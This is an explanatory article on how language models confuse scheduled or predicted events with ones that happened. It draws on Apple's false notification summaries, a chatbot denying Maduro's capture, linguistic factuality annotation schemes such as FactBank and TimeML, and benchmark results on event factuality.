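# Teaching language models to separate anticipated events from events that happened

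## How a language model comes to report an event that has not happened

Language models are programs that produce text by predicting what is likely to come next. Phones use them to shorten news alerts, and chatbots such as ChatGPT use them to answer questions about current affairs. Much of the text they draw on is about the future, including forecasts and upcoming matches, votes, product launches and court dates. A model's output sometimes states that an anticipated event has happened when it has not, and sometimes denies an event that did happen. Work on these errors comes partly from linguistics, where researchers label how certain a text makes an event appear, and partly from tests and training experiments on the models.

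### Two premature reports and a denial

On Thursday 2 January 2025 the darts player Luke Littler, then 17, won his semi-final at the PDC World Championship. The next day, before the final that evening, some iPhone users saw a summary of their BBC News notifications that began "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship". According to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features on recent iPhones, generated the summary from a story about the semi-final. The summary's other items, on South Korea and flu, were accurate. Another Apple summary that day, for the BBC Sport app, included a correct item on the darts ("Luke Littler faces Michael van Gerwen") but also a false claim that Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

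Littler then beat van Gerwen 7–3, and the BBC reported the win at 21:54. Half an hour earlier, with the match still in progress, a reader had written to the BBC that perhaps Apple's announcement "wasn't so premature".

The joke confuses whether a statement is true with whether the evidence supports it. The alert was false on Friday afternoon and true by ten at night, but the evidence for it at both times was a report that Littler had reached a final. That report was good evidence that he would play, but weak evidence about who would win. Anyone who graded the alert on Saturday by looking up the champion would have marked it correct without learning anything about whether Apple's software can tell a finalist from a winner.

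So there are two errors here, and they need separate names. A *false occurrence* is a statement that an event happened when, at the time of the statement, it had not. An *unsupported occurrence* is a statement that an event happened when the evidence shows only that people expected it, even if the statement proves true. The Littler alert was both when it appeared. Had a phone produced the same line from the same semi-final story at ten that night, it would have been an unsupported occurrence only. (The reverse also exists: a newspaper misprints a result, a model repeats it faithfully, and the statement is false but has support.)

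An earlier summary of the same kind did not later come true. On 21 November 2024 the International Criminal Court (2024) announced that its judges had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and for Yoav Gallant. An Apple summary of New York Times notifications shortened this to "Netanyahu arrested", omitting the word "warrant" and so changing the meaning. The evidence is a screenshot that a ProPublica journalist posted, which the BBC could not independently verify. A warrant orders an arrest but sets no date for it, and the arrest may never happen, so a warrant gives much weaker grounds for expecting the event than a tournament timetable does.

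A small model probably wrote these summaries. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) understood that they came from a three-billion-parameter model running on the phone itself, a tiny fraction of the size of the models behind the main chatbots. Apple switched the feature off for news apps in January 2025 and brought it back in a test version of iOS 26. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* reports that it came with a bright red warning that "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines."

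The opposite error drew wide notice a year later. On 3 January 2026, United States forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Wired magazine asked several chatbots about it. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) quotes ChatGPT's response, which opened with "That didn't happen" and added that "Nicolás Maduro has not been captured". This is a *false denial*, a statement that an event did not happen when it did. That version of ChatGPT had training data ending in September 2024, and nobody had announced the raid in advance, so the data contained neither a report nor a preview of the capture.

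The denial varied by product and by hour. Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, noted that Anthropic's Claude and Google's system had the news right that morning while ChatGPT and the search chatbot Perplexity did not, and that ChatGPT seemed to have recovered a couple of hours later. On 5 January ChatGPT gave CJR the correct answer after a web search, so CJR attributes the failure to an erratic choice about when to search. Perplexity's reply had suggested that reports of the capture "likely originate from misinformation" and had described Maduro as still president "as of late 2025". CJR calls that answer technically accurate because of the date. This seems generous, because the date applies only to the claim about the presidency and not to the denial that any invasion had taken place.

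### What can become of an announced event

The table gives seven labels for the events that news texts describe, because "happened" and "did not happen" are too few. It uses one council's budget vote as the example for all seven.

| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Someone responsible has fixed a date | "The council votes on the budget on Friday." |
| Planned | Someone intends it, perhaps with no date | "The mayor wants a budget vote this spring." |
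| Predicted | Someone judges it likely, often with no power over it | "Analysts expect the budget to pass." |
| Ongoing | It has begun and has not ended | "Councillors are voting on the budget." |
| Realised | It took place | "The council voted on the budget on Friday." |
| Postponed | It will not happen on the announced date but may happen later | "The council has put off Friday's vote." |
| Cancelled | The organisers have given it up | "The council has dropped the vote." |

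An *anticipated event* is one described in a text as scheduled, planned, intended or predicted, whether or not it later happens. A *realised event* is one that took place. The same council vote can be an anticipated event in Wednesday's newspaper and a realised event by Friday night. A *preview* is a text from before the event that describes it as expected. An *outcome report* is a text from after the due date that establishes whether the event took place. Wednesday's preview stays in the newspaper's archive, still written in the future tense, even if the council calls off the vote.

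Labels that people attach to events by hand do not always show whether the event happened. Schema.org publishes a vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents to search engines. Its list of event states, *EventStatusType*, has entries for cancelled, postponed, rescheduled, moved online and scheduled, but none reserved for an event that went ahead. The label *EventScheduled* covers an event that "is taking place or has taken place" as planned, and it is the default when the website's owner enters nothing. A concert page that nobody has updated since tickets went on sale therefore has the same status as the page for a concert that took place. A model that took this label as proof of the concert would be reporting an unsupported occurrence, just as if it had relied on a headline.

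### Three dates

Whether "will" still means the future depends on dates that often stand outside the sentence. The *document date* is the date on which someone wrote the text. The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. The *question date* is the date on which the user asks, and it decides what counts as past. Suppose that a newspaper of Wednesday 4 March 2026 prints the sentence "the vote will be held on Friday", that a model's training data end the next day, and that a user asks about the vote the following Monday:

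```
Wed 4 March      Thu 5 March         Fri 6 March    Mon 9 March
document date -- knowledge cutoff -- vote due ----- question date
```

The article's date determines which Friday the reporter meant. Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) point out in *It's High Time*, a survey of research on answering questions about time, that expressions such as "today" and "next week" are relative to the day of publication. If the date is lost, as easily happens when someone copies text from a web page, "Friday" could be any Friday.

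The answer that the sentence supports depends on when the question is asked. On Thursday 5 March, it supports the answer that the council has not voted yet and is due to vote tomorrow. At noon on Friday, it no longer settles whether the vote has happened, because it does not give a time. By Monday, the due date has passed. If this council usually keeps to its timetable, an honest answer can say that the vote probably took place, but it cannot state as fact that the council voted, let alone that the budget passed. A year later, the sentence supports the same answer as it did on Monday, but the rest of the evidence has changed. If the council did vote, somebody will almost certainly have published the result, so a thorough search that finds nothing begins to count against the vote.

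The timeline doesn't show that a text's date can be far from the date of its subject. Piryani and colleagues call the period that a document discusses its "focus time" and give the example of an article from 2013 about the Academy Awards of 2010. In a preview, the subject comes later than the text. *TimelyRAG* (2026), a system for searching collections whose documents go out of date, distinguishes the time a document entered the collection from the time of the event it describes. It gives priority to the event's time and uses the time of entry when the event's time is missing or doubtful. That fallback would be wrong by two days for Wednesday's article and by a year for a product launch announced a year ahead.

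The cutoff is also less sharp than a single date. In *Dated Data* (2024), the models studied predicted New York Times articles noticeably less well from early 2020 onwards, when the last web crawl in their training collection ended. For other material, the effective cutoff is often earlier than the one the developer reports, according to earlier work cited in *ViAdminShift* (2026), a Vietnamese test of whether models have kept up with the country's 2025 administrative reform. For an event close to the cutoff, the training data may therefore contain weeks of previews and hardly any reports of the outcome.

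### Training, prompts and retrieval

A model can get information about an event from training, which changes the model, or from text it receives when answering, which does not. *StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) examines the two sources separately, using 14 years of dated news articles and questions that each have a question date.

In the first stage, *pretraining*, the program predicts each next piece of text in a very large collection from what precedes it, and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce its errors. Liška and colleagues pretrained a model of 448 million parameters on about 10.1 million news articles from 2019 or earlier. The procedure doesn't record which events took place. It treats a preview of an event and a report of its outcome alike, as text to predict, and both affect the same parameters.

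*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller collection of text. It can be used to add knowledge. Liška and colleagues updated their 2019 model month by month through 2020, on about 100,000 new articles each time, and compared it with a model retrained from scratch on everything up to the end of 2020. A month's fine-tuning needed 95% fewer training steps than full retraining, and the model learned new facts without a drastic loss of old ones. Fine-tuning can also shape behaviour. They fine-tuned each of their models on pairs of questions and answers so that it would answer a question rather than continue it. Chatbot companies do this on a far larger scale, and this training influences whether a model hedges, contradicts its user or declines to answer.

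A *prompt* is the text a model is given to answer. In a chatbot, it includes the user's question and usually a *system prompt*, which contains instructions from the company running the service that the user does not see. A prompt can also include dates. Liška and colleagues put a line such as "Today is Wednesday, May 6, 2020" before each question and the publication date before each article. The position of a date may matter. *ViAdminShift* points out that a date in the system prompt may indicate the current date, while a date inside the question may only indicate the period the user is asking about.

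*Retrieval* means that a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. In StreamingQA, the searchable collection held 47.6 million six-sentence passages once the 2020 articles were added, and the main system fetched 20 for each question. Adding new articles to the collection brought the system up to date quickly, but a system built on the 2019 model still did worse than one built on the retrained model when both could search the same new articles. StreamingQA also found that training helped most with frequently mentioned people and places, while retrieval helped most with rarer ones. The models were very small by 2026 standards, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their magnitude.

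### Where the error enters

The false reports have different causes. Apple's summariser had the relevant text in its prompt and misread it, or at least produced a summary that changed its meaning. More knowledge of darts would not have helped, because there was not yet an outcome to know. Fixing such a misreading requires changing how the model handles words such as "will", "warrant" and "semi-final".

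ChatGPT denied the capture because it lacked the outcome. Its training data stopped about sixteen months before the capture, and on that first morning no search result filled the gap. A model that lacks the outcome tends to deny the event if it has no trace of it, but may report the event as done if it has seen many previews. However, an outdated answer does not prove that the outcome is missing. The *ViAdminShift* tests of late 2026, which included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, found that models may give the old administrative map when asked plainly and the new one when the question names the reform. The new map was in their parameters, but they gave the old one by default. On one group of questions, 12 of 16 models gave only the outdated answer at least 89% of the time when the prompt contained no date. Training on more outcome reports may do little to repair a model that has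 already absorbed them.

The remaining cause is *mistaking the present date*. Without a date in the prompt, a model has to infer the present date from its training data, which are always out of date. Models do not always accept a stated date either. Google's Gemini 3 once answered as though the year its user gave were wrong. Models also do not reliably match tense to date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that the models it tested mostly continued in the past tense, even after phrases about future events.

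In the council example, a model that mistakes Monday 9 March for the previous Thursday will answer that the vote is still to come. If the council did vote, this is a false denial, even though the model read the newspaper correctly. Giving the model the right date corrects its mistake about the present, but its only evidence is still a preview of a vote scheduled for a Friday that has now passed. If it then answers that the council voted on Friday, it has replaced a false denial with an unsupported claim that the vote happened. A test that checks only whether the vote took place will count this as an improvement.

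## Labelling events as happened, expected or unknown

To mark an answer about the council's vote as unsupported, a researcher has to know both how the newspaper described the vote and what actually happened. Linguists have studied such descriptions since the 2000s as *event factuality*, meaning whether, and how certainly, a text presents an event as having happened. They label events in news text by hand, and other researchers use the labels to train and test software. The labelling schemes mostly agree about past events but disagree about future ones, and two of them would give the same scheduled event scores with opposite signs.

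To compare the schemes, suppose that a news article of 2 March 2026 contains the line "The agency said it will launch the satellite on 14 March." The agency's statement was over when the article appeared, and every scheme treats it as a realised event, but the launch is harder to label.

### TimeML marks the words

TimeML is a markup language for events and times in text, and TimeBank is a collection of news reports annotated with it. The annotator tags the word for each event and records its tense, its polarity (affirmed or negated) and any modal word, such as "may" or "could". The annotator also tags dates, including the document date, and adds links to show whether events come before, during or after them. Another kind of link joins a verb such as "said" or "regretted" to the event it introduces, and the link's type depends on whether the verb reports, presupposes or denies the event.

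In the satellite sentence, TimeML gives "launch" future tense and positive polarity, adds a link from "said" that marks it as reported, and places it after the document date. TimeML treats "will" as a tense, not a modal, so its labels don't mark the launch as uncertain.

TimeML does not combine these pieces of information into a judgement about factuality. Saurí and Pustejovsky, in *From structure to interpretation*, give this as their reason for building a second layer on top of TimeBank. An example from their later article, *Are You Sure That This Happened?*, shows the difficulty. If several EU states "will continue to refuse to allow passengers to carry duty-free drinks", the carrying does not happen. If the states "may refuse to allow" it, the carrying is uncertain, and if they "will continue to allow" it, it is a fact. The word directly above "carry" is "allow" in all three versions,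 so the difference comes from words higher in the syntactic structure.

### FactBank's values and their owners

The second layer is *FactBank 1.0* (Sauri and Pustejovsky, 2009), which contains 208 documents from newswire and broadcast news. Each label combines a degree of certainty with a polarity. An event can be certain (CT), probable (PR) or possible (PS), and each degree can be positive or negative, so CT+ means "certainly the case" and PS− means "possibly not the case". A rare label, CTu, covers sentences such as "John knows whether Mary came", where John is certain but the reader doesn't learn whether she came. The last label, Uu, means that the source either doesn't know whether the event is a fact or doesn't commit to an answer.

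Every value belongs to a source. The text's author is always a source, and verbs of saying, knowing and believing introduce others. *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines* (Saurí, 2008), the manual for annotators, uses the example "AT&T said it would double its assets". AT&T commits itself to the doubling, so its value is CT+. The author commits only to AT&T having said so, so the author's value is Uu. To check this, the annotator tries adding "and so it did" and "but it didn't happen". Both fit, which confirms that the author has taken no position on the doubling. Replacing "said" with "knew" makes the author's value CT+ as well, because writing that a company knew something implies accepting it as true.

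Sources can also be nested. In "The newspaper reported that AT&T said it would double its assets", the doubling has four values, one each for the author, the newspaper, AT&T according to the author, and AT&T according to the newspaper. Only the last is CT+. This level of detail is useful because much of the news that reaches a language model is one outlet's account of another outlet's account of an announcement.

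Two rules keep annotators from using their own knowledge. The first is to treat all sources as equally reliable, so "Experts say China is not able to contain bird flu" and "China says it is able to" get equal weight. The second is to judge each sentence alone. For example, one article says that Iraq "said it invaded Kuwait because of disputes over oil and money". Saurí warns annotators not to record the invasion as a fact for the author, even though the rest of the article treats it as one, because this sentence gives only Iraq's word for it. Uu can therefore apply to an event that nobody disputes.

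The annotators were linguistics undergraduates working in pairs, and two adjudicators settled their disagreements. Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that two people would produce by chance:

```
kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Saurí and Pustejovsky report 0.88 for finding the words that introduce sources, 0.95 for identifying the sources and 0.82 for choosing the factuality value, each measured on 30% or 40% of the corpus. These figures are high for this kind of judgement. An earlier project that graded certainty on five levels reached 0.15, and 0.41 after its instructions became stricter. In a sample of the remaining disagreements, about two thirds came from ambiguity in the sentence itself, for instance about how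 much of it "according to an investigator" covers.

### "Will" is certain and "plans to" is unknown

For future events, annotators following the manual must ask whether the source commits to the event "as a fact in the future". A plain "will" therefore gets CT+, the same label as a plain past tense. Saurí and Pustejovsky's definition of facts explicitly includes situations that "have taken or will take place". Events that someone plans, promises, orders or wishes for get Uu, since a plan can be carried out or dropped. The table gives the author's value for seven of the manual's examples, some of them shortened.

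| Wording | Event | Value for the author |
|---|---|---|
| "A lawsuit in Germany will seek a criminal prosecution" | seek | CT+ |
| "As soon as he arrives at the institution, he will be placed under guard" | arrives | CT+ |
| "It is expected that the mounting will be completed" | completed | PR+ |
| "Soviets in Kuwait will possibly leave" | leave | PS+ |
| "Iraq has agreed to allow Soviets in Kuwait to leave" | leave | Uu |
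| "Scientists predict that invisibility will be possible" | possible | Uu (CT+ for the scientists) |
| "Apple Geniuses are reportedly unbricking iPhones" | unbricking | Uu |

This is a coherent account of what writers commit themselves to. Someone who writes that a lawsuit will seek a prosecution has taken a position, while someone who writes that Iraq has agreed to something has not said that Iraq will keep its word. But the labels are a poor guide to whether a text reports an outcome, both when the writer commits to an event and when the writer does not.

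The label CT+ (certain) covers both inspectors who visited nine sites and a lawsuit that nobody has filed. A model trained to output CT+ for both learns to recognise an author's confidence, which is useful, but it doesn't learn to tell whether the event has happened. Uu (unknown) covers both firm plans and rumours, so it applies to "The agency plans to launch the satellite on 14 March" and to "The agency is reportedly launching a satellite". A user would want very different answers from those two sentences after 14 March.

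The sources do not always preserve the distinction. If the agency "said it will launch", FactBank records CT+ for the agency and Uu for the author. If the agency "plans to launch", FactBank records only the author's Uu, because Saurí does not treat verbs of planning as introducing a source. Such verbs express what someone intends or is responsible for, not what that person believes. A press officer could use either wording for the same decision. Annotators also did not always follow the manual exactly. Under the manual, forecasters get CT+ for what they predict, but in the finished corpus some experts who "predict" trouble for the beer industry have PR+.

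The two overloaded labels also account for nearly the whole corpus. *Did It Happen?* (de Marneffe, Manning and Potts, 2012) reports that FactBank contains 13,460 labels, of which 57.6% are CT+ and 34.2% are Uu. The various "probably" and "possibly" labels make up most of the remaining 8%.

The underlying TimeML layer keeps some of the information that the labels lose. It marks "will seek" as future tense and keeps "plans" as a separate word. Studies of anticipated events that use FactBank should therefore use both layers. Several later projects have copied only the factuality values, which leaves this information out.

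### What ordinary readers conclude

De Marneffe and her co-authors doubted that people read newspapers the way FactBank's annotators had to. They recruited 177 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked ten of them about each of 642 sentences from the corpus. The readers used FactBank's labels, except CTu, to say whether the event "did (or will) happen". They were not told to set aside what they knew about the world.

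At least six of the ten readers agreed on 500 of the sentences. FactBank had labelled 156 of these Uu, but the majority of readers chose Uu for only 21 of them and CT+ for 94. Most of the disagreement comes from reported speech. When a company said that its chief financial officer had resigned, all ten readers took the resignation as certain, but FactBank's rule treats the author as uncommitted.

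Readers also bring expectations to future events, and their judgements recover some of the information lost under Uu. One sentence said that a campaign group "plans to hold a news conference" on Tuesday. Five readers called the conference certain and five called it probable, although the manual prescribes "unknown" for plans. The software that de Marneffe and colleagues trained on such votes did worse, giving a probability of 0.78 to the conference certainly not happening, because it treated "hold" as a kind of negation. Readers interpreted the word "expected" differently depending on the event. All ten thought it probable that new computers "expected to reach the market early next year" would do so, but six said only that it was possible that a brewer "expected" to raise its share of American beer sales to 42.5% would succeed. Firms control their launch dates much better than their market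 share, and the readers seem to have allowed for that.

Agreement was lower than among FactBank's trained annotators. The multi-annotator kappa was 0.53 over all the labels, 0.66 after merging them into positive, negative and unknown, and 0.25 for "unknown" alone. De Marneffe and colleagues argue that much of this variation is real and that a dataset should keep the spread of votes instead of a single label. In a quarter of the sentences, two different labels had at least three votes each. Keeping the votes seems right for anticipated events, since five votes for "certain" and five for "probable" fairly describe how people judge a planned news conference. But the votes measure people's expectations and are little evidence of how often such conferences go ahead.

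The wording "did (or will) happen" is a problem here because it puts past and future events under the same label, CT+. The five readers who marked the news conference as certain meant that it would take place. If a dataset builder converted their CT+ labels to "happened", the training data would include an unsupported claim that the conference took place.

### Two scales with opposite answers

Other researchers replaced the labels with numbers. In *Event Detection and Factuality Assessment with Non-Expert Supervision*, Lee, Artzi and colleagues (2015) built a dataset later called UW, after the University of Washington. They asked paid workers to rate how likely it was that an event "did or will happen according to the author", from −3 (certainly not) to 3 (certainly), with 0 meaning that the author showed no leaning. Each event's score is the average of five ratings. To test reliability,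 they compared the averages from separate groups of five workers on a sample of 100 sentences and found a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

On this scale, planned and ordered events can fall between unknown and happened. In a sentence about embassies that "were ordered to set up barriers", the ordering scores 3.0 and the setting up 2.6. FactBank's rule for orders would label the setting up Uu. The same difference appears across the corpus. Lee and colleagues compared their ratings, rounded to whole numbers, with FactBank's labels for the same events. Of the 1,898 events FactBank labels Uu, only 95 were rated 0, while 1,335, or 70%, were rated 2 or 3.

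So the UW scale separates a firm plan from a faint hope, but not from a slightly doubtful report of a past event. Because "did or will" again combines past and future, either could score 2.6.

The "It Happened" dataset asks a different question. It belongs to Universal Decompositional Semantics, a project that breaks meaning down into simple questions for people without linguistic training. Rudinger, White and Van Durme (2018), in *Neural models of factuality*, extended it to 27,289 events from weblogs, emails, reviews and similar texts. The annotator first says whether, according to the author, the event has already happened or is happening now, and then gives a confidence from 0 to 4. To compare the results with UW's, Rudinger and colleagues averaged the confidence ratings and converted them:

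```
score = +3/4 x confidence   if the event has happened or is happening
score = -3/4 x confidence   if it has not
```

A fully confident "yes" becomes 3 and a fully confident "no" becomes −3. Annotators were told to mark future events as not having happened, so events under "will" average −1.88, as they usually haven't happened yet. Events under "might" (−1.25) and "may" (−0.38) average higher because they could already have happened.

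This question is the most useful so far for catching false occurrences, because it is directly about whether the event is over or under way. Its drawback is that all other events fall on the negative side of the scale. Events after "plan to" average −2.42, after "promise to" −2.34 and after "hope to" −2.49, so a plan and a hope are almost indistinguishable. "Will launch" and "did not launch" also both get negative scores, although an answer that changed the first into the second could become a false denial.

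Two annotators gave the same answer to the "happened" question 84% of the time, for a kappa of 0.66. The kappa is much lower than the raw agreement because, by the formula above, the annotators would have agreed about 53% of the time by chance.

The difference in questions causes a problem when someone pools the data. A confident "will" scores close to 3 in a version of FactBank converted to this scale and close to −2 in "It Happened", so a model trained on the combined scores, with no mark of their origin, would be given contradictory answers about scheduled events. When Rudinger and colleagues trained models on several datasets that included "It Happened", they gave each dataset its own final stage of calculation, so the model could learn different answers for each. Even so, 12 of the 50 worst errors that one such model made on "It Happened" involved future events. Faulty grammar in the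 source texts and mistaken annotations each accounted for slightly more (16 and 13, with some overlap), so the clash of definitions is at most part of the explanation.

### Giving time its own label

The obvious remedy is to label certainty and time separately instead of combining them in one number. MEANTIME, a small multilingual news corpus from 2016, does this, and so does FactA, an evaluation exercise for Italian held the same year. FactA's description, hosted by the Italian research institute FBK, lists three attributes for each event: certainty (how sure the main source is), polarity (whether the text affirms or negates the event) and time (past or present, future, or underspecified). A firm announcement is then labelled certain, positive and future, so later users can't mistake it for a report that the event happened, as long as the time label stays attached.

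FactA's time label combines past and present, so it doesn't distinguish a vote in progress from a completed one. The EventStatus corpus does, labelling each event as past, ongoing or future in 4,500 English and Spanish news articles about civil unrest, such as protests and strikes. Its developers found that tense is often a poor guide. In "the union threatened a strike", the only verb is in the past tense, but the strike, if it happens, is in the future. They compiled a list of such forward-looking verbs to help their software. The corpus covers only civil unrest, and its "future" label does not distinguish a scheduled strike from one that someone merely fears.

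In MATRES, a 2018 scheme for ordering events in time, annotators place the events that make up the story on a main axis and put intentions, opinions and hypotheses on separate axes. They compare only events on the same axis. If police "tried to restore order" and people died, annotators don't have to decide whether order was restored before or after the deaths, since it may never have been restored. In a pilot with expert annotators, using separate axes and comparing only the starting points of events raised kappa from the 0.60s usual for such work to the 0.80s. Much of the disagreement among annotators came from asking them to order events that might not have happened, and the same problem applies to anticipated events.

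More recent work has not always kept these refinements. *Maven-Fact* (2024), a large dataset, sorts events into facts, possibilities and impossibilities.

### The satellite sentence under seven schemes

The table shows how each scheme labels "launch" in the satellite sentence. The last column shows the labels for a sentence that reports an outcome, "The agency said it launched the satellite on 14 March." The entries for schemes that rely on ordinary readers are estimates from similar sentences. EventStatus does not cover satellites, but the table treats it as if it did.

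| Scheme | "said it will launch" | "said it launched" |
|---|---|---|
| TimeML | Future tense, positive, reported | Past tense, positive, reported |
| FactBank | Author Uu, agency CT+ | Author Uu, agency CT+ |
| Readers' votes (de Marneffe and colleagues) | Mostly CT+ or PR+ | Mostly CT+ |
| UW scale | About 2 to 3 | About 2 to 3 |
| "It Happened" | Negative, around −2 | Positive |
| FactA | Certain, future, positive | Certain, past or present, positive |
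| EventStatus | Future | Past |

FactBank's labels are identical in the two columns, and the UW scores and readers' votes nearly so. Someone who trained a model on any of those three alone would be rewarding it for treating an announcement of a launch and a report of one as the same thing. TimeML, "It Happened", FactA and EventStatus do separate them. FactA comes closest to what a dataset of anticipated events needs, because it records the agency's certainty and the launch's place in the future side by side. (The entry assumes that the agency counts as the main source. If the author does, the certainty is underspecified.)

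No row records whether the satellite was launched on 14 March, because these schemes describe texts, and the article is dated 2 March, before the outcome could be known.

### A record that keeps the outcome apart

A dataset for this purpose can combine FactBank's sources and degrees of certainty, FactA's separate time label and EventStatus's "ongoing" label, and add separate fields for the outcome. Here is the record for the satellite, assuming the launch was delayed by three days.

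| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Launch of the satellite, due 14 March 2026 |
| Document date | 2 March 2026 |
| Source | The agency, according to the article's author |
| Certainty | Certain |
| Polarity | Positive |
| Time relative to document date | Future |
| *Outcome* | *Launched on 17 March, not on 14 March* |
| *Evidence for the outcome* | *Report of the launch, published 18 March* |
| *Date of last check* | *20 March 2026* |

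A second record for the same event marks the author's own position as uncommitted. Where the certainty is Uu, the annotator should also copy out the words that led to that label, such as "plans to", "ordered" or "reportedly". This takes a few seconds and distinguishes plans from rumours.

The document date shows which March the article refers to and when the source took its position. Saurí and Pustejovsky point out that a source can take different positions at different times, and their formal definition of an event's factuality includes when the source committed itself, although their software leaves this out. Their example is Colin Powell, who denied in 2001 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and in 2004 defended the position that it had had them. If a second article, on 12 March, gives the 17th as the new date, that article gets a new record. The old record stays unchanged because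 the space agency was certain on 2 March.

The outcome fields start as "unknown" and must not change to "did not happen" merely because nobody has checked. They should be filled in only from a report of the outcome, not from another preview, however recent or confident. Ideally, the person who labels the text never sees the outcome, for much the same reason that FactBank's annotators had to ignore what they knew about Kuwait. An annotator who knows that the satellite reached orbit will tend to read "will launch" as more certain than it is, while one who knows about the delay will start to notice hedges.

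Once the dates are recorded, a program can work out the correct answer for any question date. A "yes" based only on the article is a false occurrence on 15 March. Once the satellite is up on the 17th, the same answer is true but unsupported. From 18 March, a model that has found the report has good reason to say yes. The labels for the 2 March article are the same on all three days.

Agreement between annotators should be measured separately for each field. Two people will rarely differ over the document date but will fairly often differ over whether "is set to" is certain or probable, so a single kappa for the whole record would mostly reflect how many easy fields it contains. A second annotator should also label the outcome, because people can disagree about whether a launch that failed after forty seconds counts as a launch. That question should be settled before anyone uses the dataset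 to mark a model wrong.

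## Testing whether models read plans in a text as plans

A model given a text doesn't need to remember an event to report it correctly. If it turns "the council votes on Friday" into "the council voted", it has misread the text. Researchers have tested this kind of reading on encyclopedia articles, news, invented sentences and hospital records. Most of the models they used were released in 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The findings about the kinds of mistakes models make, and about the side effects of prompts meant to prevent them, are likely to stay useful for longer.

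### Why overall accuracy hides the error

Suppose that a newspaper page mentions 100 events, of which 90 have happened and 10 are plans. A model labels eight of them as plans, and six of those eight really are. Its *precision* on plans, the share of its "plan" labels that are right, is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Its *recall*, the share of the real plans that it found, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. F1 is an average of the two that stays low if either one is low:

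```
F1 = 2 x precision x recall / (precision + recall)
```

The F1 score is 67% for plans and 97% for events that happened. *Macro-F1* is the unweighted average of the class scores, here 82%, so the ten plans count as much as the ninety past events. Overall accuracy is 94%, even though the model mistook four of the ten plans for events that had happened. A program that always answered "happened" would have an accuracy of 90% and a macro-F1 of 47%.

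The imbalance is greater in *Maven-Fact*, whose documents are Wikipedia articles, mostly about past events. Of its 112,276 events, 105,209 are labeled CT+ (certain fact). The others are 3,874 possible events, 2,330 that certainly did not happen, 540 that possibly did not, and 323 unknown. A model that labeled every event CT+ would have an accuracy of 94% and a macro-F1 of about 19%.

The agreement between annotators also needs to be corrected for chance. Two groups labelled the same 100 documents and agreed 96.1% of the time. If those documents had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, the groups would have agreed about 88% of the time by chance, which makes the kappa about 0.68. That is respectable, but lower than the kappa for FactBank's annotators.

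*Maven-Fact* takes its labels from FactBank but explains CT+ as "already occurred", which FactBank does not require. It has no label for a scheduled event, so a planned launch presumably has to be labelled "possible" or "unknown", like rumours and guesses. The scores therefore measure how well a model recognises that an event is not a plain fact, and only indirectly how well it recognises a plan.

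### Factuality labels and step-by-step prompts

The best model that the dataset's developers fine-tuned was a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018. It reached a macro-F1 of 47.6%. Its F1 was 96.3% on facts, 46.8% on possible events and 3.1% on unknown ones, and it recognised only 37.5% of the possible events as possible. GPT-4, which had five worked examples in its prompt and no special training, reached 40.2%, or 42.8% when the prompt also told it to reason in steps. (To save money, the developers ran the large models on a sample of 2,000 events.)

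*Maven-Fact* concludes that large language models perform worse than fine-tuned models, especially on events that are not facts. That is true on average, but GPT-4 had an F1 of 49.8% on possible events, higher than any of the fine-tuned models. Possible events are the class closest to plans, so GPT-4 was arguably the best model in the comparison at recognizing plans.

The paper also reports mixed results for step-by-step prompting, though it states that the method "significantly improves" the large models. The table gives each model's scores with the direct prompt, then with the step-by-step prompt.

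| Model | Macro-F1 (%) | Recall of facts (%) | Recall of possible events (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40.2 → 42.8 | 94.6 → 94.2 | 56.3 → 58.6 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 24.0 → 27.0 | 75.3 → 62.6 | 38.3 → 71.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.7 → 24.4 | 80.7 → 70.3 | 39.8 → 38.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.9 → 15.1 | 53.0 → 27.9 | 7.8 → 47.7 |

Two models improved and two got worse. With either prompt, GPT-3.5 scored below the 19% that a program gets by labeling every event a fact. Even GPT-4's gain is fragile, because it comes from the two rarest labels. Its recall on events that possibly did not happen rose from 11.8% to 23.5%, which is consistent with going from two to four correct answers out of 17.

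The prompt explains much of the pattern. It instructs the model to work out who is narrating, look for words such as "may", check for negation and, if still in doubt, choose "not a fact". The developers wrote it for a different job, pre-sorting the training data with GPT-3.5 so that people would check every event that might not be a fact. In a trial on 500 events, it caught 97.4% of the non-facts but recognised only 16.5% of the facts. That is sensible for sorting, because an annotator can correct a mislabelled fact in a few seconds, but a chatbot that applied the same rule would label most facts as non-facts.

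The developers also gave the models extra information about each event, such as its participants, place and time. One fine-tuned model's score rose from 47.1% to 49.3%, the best in the paper, while GPT-4's fell to 37.6%. The developers had expected the extra information to help because an event with a stated time has probably happened. That is usually true in an encyclopedia, but it would be a harmful rule to learn for news, where an event like "launch on 14 March" has a date only because somebody scheduled it.

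GPT-4 was worse at finding the words that made an event negative or uncertain (19.5% F1) than at labeling the event (42.5% F1), so asking it for the evidence behind a label was not a safeguard.

A smaller experiment tested whether factuality labels help a model answer questions. GPT-4 wrote yes-or-no questions about articles in the dataset, each about an event that was not a fact, and three experts checked them and kept 450. Llama 3 and GPT-4 then answered the questions with no labels, with labels predicted by a fine-tuned model, and with the correct labels.

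| Information given | Llama 3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Article only | 77.6% | 83.3% |
| Article and predicted labels | 86.2% | 94.4% |
| Article and correct labels | 88.9% | 97.8% |

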